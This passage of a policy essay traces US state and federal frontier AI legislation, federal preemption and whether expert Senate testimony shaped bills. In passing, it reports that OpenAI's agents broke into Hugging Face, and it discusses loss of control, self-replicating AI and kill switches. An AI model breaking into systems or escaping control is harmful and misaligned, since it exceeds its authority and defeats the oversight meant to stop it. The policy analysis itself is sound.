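New York's RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53 but became much more like it. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed that ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

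New York's final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law. They must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and large developers must register with it. The attorney general can sue for the penalties. New York has come closest to the agency the professors wanted, but a developer does not need the office's approval to release a model.

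From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers to have an independent audit every year to check whether they comply with their safeguards, a duty no other state had imposed, Broadband Breakfast reported. The audits should make it harder for a company to publish a plan and ignore it. But as with the FRONTIER Act's compliance audits, a company with a poor plan can pass if it follows the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the law.

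Two California bills concern AI auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but it would have given companies a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors through which people could report misconduct. A register helps only if someone needs an audit, and the legal defence in SB 813 could reward companies for choosing a lenient certifier.

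A similar attempt failed in Utah, a Republican state. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and plans to protect children who use chatbots. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the senate. In June, Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

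### The six requests in state law

| Request | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The three state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences and an agency | No licence; a Board of Frontier Models | Published safety plans in California and New York; an oversight office in New York; annual audits in Illinois | Weakened into disclosure and audits |
| Red lines | No release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban on a model behaviour | Not adopted |
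| Recall and shutdown | Shutdown capability | Incident reports in California and New York | Weakened into incident reporting |
| Public safety research | A public computing cluster | A consortium to plan the cluster in California | Weakened into planning |
| Oversight of computing power | Customer checks by companies that rent out clusters | A computing threshold that helps determine which developers are covered | Weakened; no register of chips or training runs |
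| International coordination | None | None | Not adopted |

The first two law columns show how much was dropped because of the governors' objections. SB 1047 included something from five of the six families of proposals, while the enacted laws mainly kept the parts that let a company decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### What a state cannot do

The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could not have joined the agreement Bengio wanted. States also have little room to make foreign policy through trade. Massachusetts made it harder for companies that did business with Burma to win state contracts, but the Supreme Court struck down the law in 2000 because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state law controlling exports of AI chips would face the same problem.

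States already license doctors, insurers and many other businesses, and nothing in the Constitution plainly stops them from licensing AI developers. They can also set conditions for products made elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California enforce a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise most of the pigs. California could try a similar rule for unlicensed AI models, though developers would challenge it.

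A state could only partly recall an AI model. It could order a company to stop offering the model to the state's residents, but the model could keep running for everyone else. Such an order would do little about an AI agent that breaks into computers, since an agent running in a Texas data centre can reach a hospital in California. Disclosure laws don't have this limit, because once a company publishes a safety plan for California, people in every state can read it.

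States could also pay for safety research or require a register of the data centres within their borders. But they cannot see most classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, which testers need to test for some of the most serious risks. A federal laboratory would be better at those tests than even a well-funded state office.

### State wording in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act takes its main terms almost directly from California's SB 53. Both use the same computing threshold, require a "frontier AI framework" and set the same casualty and damage figures for a catastrophic risk. The version Congress received in July 2026 makes one important improvement by counting loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it did not have to report the Hugging Face attack.

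Copying state law makes a federal bill easier to pass because Anthropic and OpenAI have already helped negotiate the requirements and are less likely to resist them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the strategy "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts. This helps explain why the federal drafts require plans and reports, which the companies have accepted, rather than licences.

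The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. But Roll Call noted that the draft made no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. The freeze would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

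The draft's transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years along with the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States would then have regained their powers, but would have needed time to pass new laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption. Its section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Keith reported that Fiefia still criticised a three-year provision in the bill at a December panel, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no time limit. Fiefia may have been thinking of the June draft. If the clause has no expiry date, the bill replaced a broad, temporary freeze with a narrower one that would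 last until Congress changed the law.

Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the clause uses the word "new", and a state could argue that a duty it enacted before the federal law is not new. The companies would argue the opposite, and a court would have to decide.

The clause would also stop states from adding to their reporting and audit rules, the mildest parts of the professors' list, but it doesn't expressly stop them from requiring licences, forbidding a model to copy itself or ordering a shutdown. A company could still argue that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme. The June draft would have blocked far more of these laws, at least while the freeze lasted.

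Trahan's rewrite of the bill, which she outlined on 19 November, would make the clause a federal floor, meaning it would override only weaker state laws. It would also let federal officials order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards.

The Senate negotiators also planned to override state AI laws, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators published no text, so it isn't clear which laws they meant. Business Today reported that Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

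### One rule or many?

Supporters of a single rule say companies can't reasonably follow fifty different ones. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said such a patchwork would make the United States fall behind China, as quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

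CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). More than 90% of that is extra tax revenue, which the group expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption and provides little information about what the frontier safety laws cost.

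The burden of those laws looks small. A developer has to send incident reports to different offices on different timetables and keep its safety plans consistent with several statutes. The main duties in California and New York apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, warned that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses, but his argument is stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring or privacy, which can affect far more companies.

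A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. If an AI model helps someone release a virus, it doesn't matter much which state the developer is in. Fiefia thinks the federal government should deal with such risks, although his own Utah bill partly covers them. He thinks states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, which is fairly close to the division in the FRONTIER Act.

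The main argument for state authority is that the states have acted and Congress hasn't. California took one year to replace a vetoed bill with a law, while none of the federal bills on frontier safety has reached the House or Senate floor. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They feared that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge many other state laws. Some conservatives object too. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

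In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause answers part of his objection. Penalties would also be higher under the federal bill than in California because its fines can build up daily. State attorneys general could enforce some of its duties.

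Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued but before any court had ruled, Broadband Breakfast reported. Relying on state law alone is risky even if Congress never overrides it, because a state legislature may back down rather than fight the federal government for years.

A federal floor seems best because it would protect people in states without an AI law and let other states go further. But Congress would have to say how to compare two laws. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the federal bill's 72 hours, but its 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases is stricter. If a judge had to decide which law was more protective as a whole, companies and states could argue about it for years. If Congress required each duty to be compared separately, a developer would report urgent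 incidents to California within 24 hours and all critical incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

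## Did the testimony cause any of these provisions?

No public evidence shows that Russell's or Bengio's testimony caused a provision in any federal bill. The best candidate seems to be the licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023, about six weeks after the professors asked for licences, but Hawley had already proposed a licensing system in early June, seven weeks before they testified. The testimony may have made the senators more confident, but that kind of influence is hard to detect.

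### Why resemblance proves so little

Executives, think tanks and foreign governments also published AI plans in 2023 that overlapped with the professors' proposals, so a senator could have taken an idea such as audits from any of them. A chair who already wants a new agency can also invite experts who will ask for one, and the later bill will match their testimony even if it changed nobody's mind.

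Much of the persuasion happens outside hearings. By September 2023 Sam Altman had shown ChatGPT to more than 100 members of Congress and discussed regulation privately with many of them (Kang, 2023, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*). According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the July hearing, Blumenthal mentioned a conversation with Dario Amodei about how Anthropic tested for biological dangers. The senators who ran the private AI forums later that year invited all their colleagues and relevant staff, according to Senator Mike Rounds's office. If an expert changed a bill at one of those forums, or in a phone call with the staff member drafting it, the hearing record would not show it.

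A match between testimony and a bill is stronger evidence of influence if it was unlikely without the witness. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts by putting the chance that a witness influenced a bill at 20%. The bill requires licences, which had a probability of 90% if the witness had influence and 80% otherwise. The observer should raise the chance of influence only to 22%, because the requirement was likely either way. An unusual phrase from the testimony would be much stronger evidence. If it would appear in 30% of bills the witness influenced and 1% of the others, finding it would raise the chance from 20% to 88%. Not finding it would lower the chance only to 15%, because most bills the witness influenced wouldn't contain it either.

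### What better evidence would look like

The best evidence is a sponsor's statement that a named witness changed the bill. Blumenthal came close in July 2023. He told the professors that earlier panelists had wanted AI companies to lose the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and that he and Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill "based on that feedback". The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, named Altman, but only as one of three witnesses who agreed that Congress had to act. Both senators had criticised Section 230 for years, so the public credit may have been partly good manners.

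A citation in a bill's findings or in a committee report is nearly as good evidence of influence, because staff write those passages to explain why the bill exists. But committees generally write reports only on bills they approve, and most of the frontier safety bills never won committee approval, so a lack of citations is weak evidence against influence.

Distinctive wording shared by the testimony and the provision is the next strongest evidence, if nobody else was using the same words. A change in a member's position after a hearing is weaker evidence, because the member will also have read the news and met lobbyists in the same weeks.

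The order of events is the weakest evidence of causation. For instance, Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face attack, but its text had been written before OpenAI's disclosure.

Secondhand summaries can also mislead. In a memo written on the day of the May 2023 hearing, the law firm Akin Gump (2023) said that "witnesses" advocated licensing, but IBM's witness disagreed with Altman's and Marcus's proposals, as PBS's *Watch live* noted. Another law firm's account, Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023), lists "safety brakes" among Russell's recommendations, but Blumenthal had used that phrase at the hearing and attributed it to Microsoft.

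### What political scientists have found

Political scientists know more about how committees choose witnesses than about what witnesses achieve. In *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some types of witnesses provided more analytical information than others. They also found that partisan considerations affected how much committees relied on outsiders and which outsiders they chose. That supports the worry about selection, but they did not set out to measure whether a witness changed a bill.

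In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015), John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp followed ideas from bill to bill by comparing text. Their program finds the passage where two texts match best, adding points for words that appear in the same order in both and subtracting points for gaps and mismatches. Biologists use the same method to compare DNA. The researchers also discounted legal boilerplate, which appears in otherwise unrelated bills. They traced parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 to bills that other members had introduced separately.

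Searching for shared wording works best when someone gives a legislator finished text. In 2019 an investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 state bills largely copied from model bills written by companies and interest groups. Professors rarely write bill text. Russell told the Senate that companies should have to use a kill switch if their systems "replicate themselves", while one trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act is a system gaining access to its own weights without permission. The ideas are close, but a text-matching program would find almost no shared wording.

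A randomised experiment provides the best evidence that researchers can affect what members of Congress write. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned about 100 congressional offices either to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy or to a control group. Offices in the programme later introduced bills that made more use of research. Because assignment was random, earlier sympathy for researchers cannot easily explain the difference. But the programme built working relationships with staff, which is very different from an afternoon of testimony, and a bill that makes more use of research will not necessarily pass.

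Nobody assigns witnesses to committees at random, so for the AI bills there is no substitute for going through the dates and documents.

### Who called for licences first?

| Date in 2023 | Who | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Sam Altman, OpenAI | A new agency that licenses the most capable systems |
| 16 May | Gary Marcus, New York University | An agency, and a safety review before wide release |
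| 25 May | Microsoft | A new agency and licences |
| 7 June | Hawley | Licences for companies working on generative AI |
| 22 June | CSET's executive director | Possibly a new body to license AI software |
| 25 July | Blumenthal, in his opening statement | An agency, and licences for high-risk development |
| 25 July | Russell and Bengio | An agency and licences |
| 8 September | Blumenthal and Hawley | The framework |

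Altman asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Marcus proposed something closer to the way regulators approve medicines. Four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported an agency at the same hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Some of them had already considered the idea. Graham had recently suggested licences for social media platforms at another hearing, according to *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, by Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that opposes such licences. Peter Welch, another of the four, was working with Bennet on the Digital Platform Commission Act, which Bennet had first introduced in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

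Microsoft proposed licences nine days after Altman did. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that the company compared them to the rules that require banks to guard against fraud and money laundering.

In May, Senator Josh Hawley had doubted that an agency would work and suggested lawsuits instead. Three weeks later he published five principles for AI legislation, which still put lawsuits first but added a licensing system as the fifth, according to his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023). He did not say who should issue the licences, so he may have kept his doubts about agencies. He also told reporters to expect "significant, bipartisan action" from himself and Blumenthal soon, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023).

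Licensing was already a public dispute by 10 July. Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) reported that IBM called it "an enormous obstacle" and that critics warned open-source models would suffer first because no single company controls them. Russell and Bengio joined this argument two weeks later.

### What the senators took from the July hearing

The outline of the September framework existed before either professor testified. All five of Hawley's June principles reappear in it: licences, the right to sue, personal data, limits on children's use, and keeping AI technology from China. Transparency is the only one of the framework's five headings that had no principle of its own in June, but Hawley had already given it as a reason for licensing.

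The framework's wording provides little more evidence that the professors influenced it. The provision closest to Russell's testimony gives users a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system. He had asked for exactly that, but California had required some bots to identify themselves since 2019. The framework's most distinctive phrase, "safety brakes", is Microsoft's, and the text published by Senator Blumenthal's office changed its meaning. Microsoft and Russell had wanted a way to shut a system down, whereas the framework's safety brakes include telling people when AI makes decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review.

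Bengio's testimony is easier to trace in Blumenthal's remarks than in the senators' framework. Blumenthal had read the witnesses' written statements before the hearing, so his opening remarks could reflect them. In those remarks he said he wanted the new agency to fund research on "countermeasures" against AI that escapes control. Countermeasures were one of Bengio's three main requests, and neither Altman's proposal nor Hawley's principles had included them. Blumenthal asked about them again later, and his office's summary of the session, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, featured them. Bengio probably influenced Blumenthal's thinking on this point, but the framework published six weeks later left countermeasures out.

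Senator Josh Hawley seems to have focused on other issues. His office's summary of the hearing, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), began with the role of large technology companies, supply chains and the movement of AI jobs overseas.

Kang wrote that the senators had drawn the framework's proposals from two earlier hearings with AI experts, "including Mr. Altman". One was the July hearing, so Russell and Bengio share some of the credit, but Kang did not name them. Opening the next hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal described all three hearings as "a means to that end", meaning legislation. He said conversations with industry leaders such as Brad Smith of Microsoft had encouraged him, and he recalled asking Altman about his greatest fear. He did not mention Russell or Bengio, according to his office's transcript, *Blumenthal Delivers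 Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

The evidence that the July testimony produced the licensing proposal is therefore weak. The framework would almost certainly still have called for licences without Russell and Bengio. The evidence that the May hearing did so is stronger, because Hawley changed his position soon afterwards and both senators cited Altman. Marcus may have helped, since senators can more easily trust a company's request for regulation when a well-known critic of the industry makes a similar one, but neither senator is on record as saying that Marcus influenced him.

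### CSET's claim

Georgetown University's CSET gave itself more credit. After the senators published the framework, CSET recalled that its executive director had told the House Science Committee in June that the country "may need" a new agency or organisation, in part to license AI software. CSET then said it hoped its work "continues to inform" proposals like the framework, which implies that its work had already done so.

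CSET offered no evidence for this beyond the resemblance. Its director had testified to a different committee in the other chamber, two weeks after Hawley's principles and five weeks after Altman. CSET may have advised the senators privately, but it mentions no meeting and quotes no senator in its account. Blumenthal and Hawley did invite CSET's Helen Toner to testify in September 2024, according to the Blumenthal office's announcement, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. That shows they valued her expertise a year later, when the framework was already finished.

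CSET's claim to have informed export controls is more plausible. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021, the year before the government imposed its first broad controls on AI chips, and experts who work in government can take part in policy decisions directly.

### Russell's chips: a distinctive idea with no bill

No bill includes Russell's plan for computers that run only programs they can prove safe. Such a bill would have been strong evidence of his influence, because no company was lobbying for the rule and no senator had proposed it.

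The senators showed little interest in Russell's plan at the hearing. After he explained it, Blumenthal handed the questioning to Hawley, who asked Amodei where most AI chips were made and whether Congress should restrict components from China. No senator asked Russell about the plan, and Blumenthal's summary of the hearing left it out, although it quoted Russell on recall.

Foster's planned bill, which would make chips check for a licence before connecting, is the closest thing to a successor to Russell's proposal. It would still be poor evidence that Russell's testimony influenced Congress, because Foster could have got the idea elsewhere. He has designed chips himself, and in January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published a detailed report on building controls into AI chips. On the evidence so far, Russell's testimony had no detectable effect on legislation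 in this area. This is weak evidence about academics' influence in general, since the plan would have been very hard to carry out whoever had proposed it.

### The chatbot bill: a response to deaths

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after parents told senators how chatbots had harmed their children. When Blumenthal urged his committee colleagues to support the bill, he told them to "listen to the parents and children" and thanked the parents in the room, according to his office. This statement by a sponsor connects the bill to the people who testified, and it is much better evidence than any connecting the professors to the framework.

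But Hawley had already proposed stopping companies from offering generative AI to children in his June 2023 principles, more than two years before the parents spoke at the hearing. The deaths probably explain why the bill advanced and may explain its criminal penalties, but they do not explain why Hawley originally wanted to restrict children's access.

The evidence that the parents influenced the bill is strong. One academic, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, may also have influenced it, but this is unproven. The bill as introduced forbade chatbots to claim to be licensed professionals, much as he had asked at the parents' hearing. The match in substance is closer than it was for the 2023 licences, and the bill followed the testimony just as quickly. But the American Psychological Association, where Prinstein also works, had been pressing federal regulators on the point since early 2025,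 and California enacted a similar ban for health care that October.

The parents were witnesses too, so the case shows only that testimony may work better after the harm has happened, not that it is useless.

### Does testimony work slowly?

A defender of the professors could reply that it is too soon to judge their influence, because witnesses may make an idea familiar long before events lead a politician to take it up. Two classic works support this view. Carol Weiss argued in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977) that research seldom determines a particular policy and more often changes how officials think about a problem. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He found that academics affected the options under discussion more than which problems got attention, and had more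 effect in the long run than in the short run. He called the slow process of getting people used to an idea "softening up".

The record since 2023 fits this account fairly well. Proposals for licences and shutdown powers returned to Congress in 2026, and Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, included the audits and incident reporting that Bengio had supported in 2023. But the draft's sponsors had a closer source in California's law, and the other revived proposals also have other possible explanations. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill uses the word "scheming", which became common among AI researchers after the testing organisation Apollo Research published experiments on it in December 2024. The senators' staff were evidently reading newer work than the July testimony.

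The theory that testimony caused these provisions must also be falsifiable. If any similar bill within ten years counts as a success, almost every witness will seem influential. A fair test would compare the behavior of people who heard the testimony with that of similar people who did not.

One way to test whether the testimony had an effect is to compare senators who attended the hearing with those who didn't. The printed record lists 5 of the subcommittee's 11 members as present on 25 July 2023, and 4 of them (Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn) have since sponsored or negotiated bills on AI testing or standards. But senators who already care about AI are more likely to attend, and John Kennedy, who was absent, later wrote a kill switch bill. A researcher would need data from many hearings, and absences that had nothing to do with the subject. Cancelled flights might provide some,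 since senators sometimes travel shortly before a hearing. Blumenthal arrived late that afternoon, having landed less than an hour earlier.

A second approach would be to record when each member first used a term such as "recall" or "self-replication" about AI in a speech, letter or bill. If the hearing influenced senators, those who attended should have used the terms before colleagues with similar interests did, and before the terms became common in the press.

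The most direct evidence would be drafts, emails and interviews with the staff who wrote the framework. Researchers can interview the staff now, though they may remember their own part best. Most Senate committee records remain closed for at least 20 years, so historians will probably have to wait until the 2040s for the subcommittee's files.

Any of these tests should treat bills written after July 2026 separately. Once OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, members of Congress could learn from the news, rather than from testimony, why someone might want to switch an AI system off.
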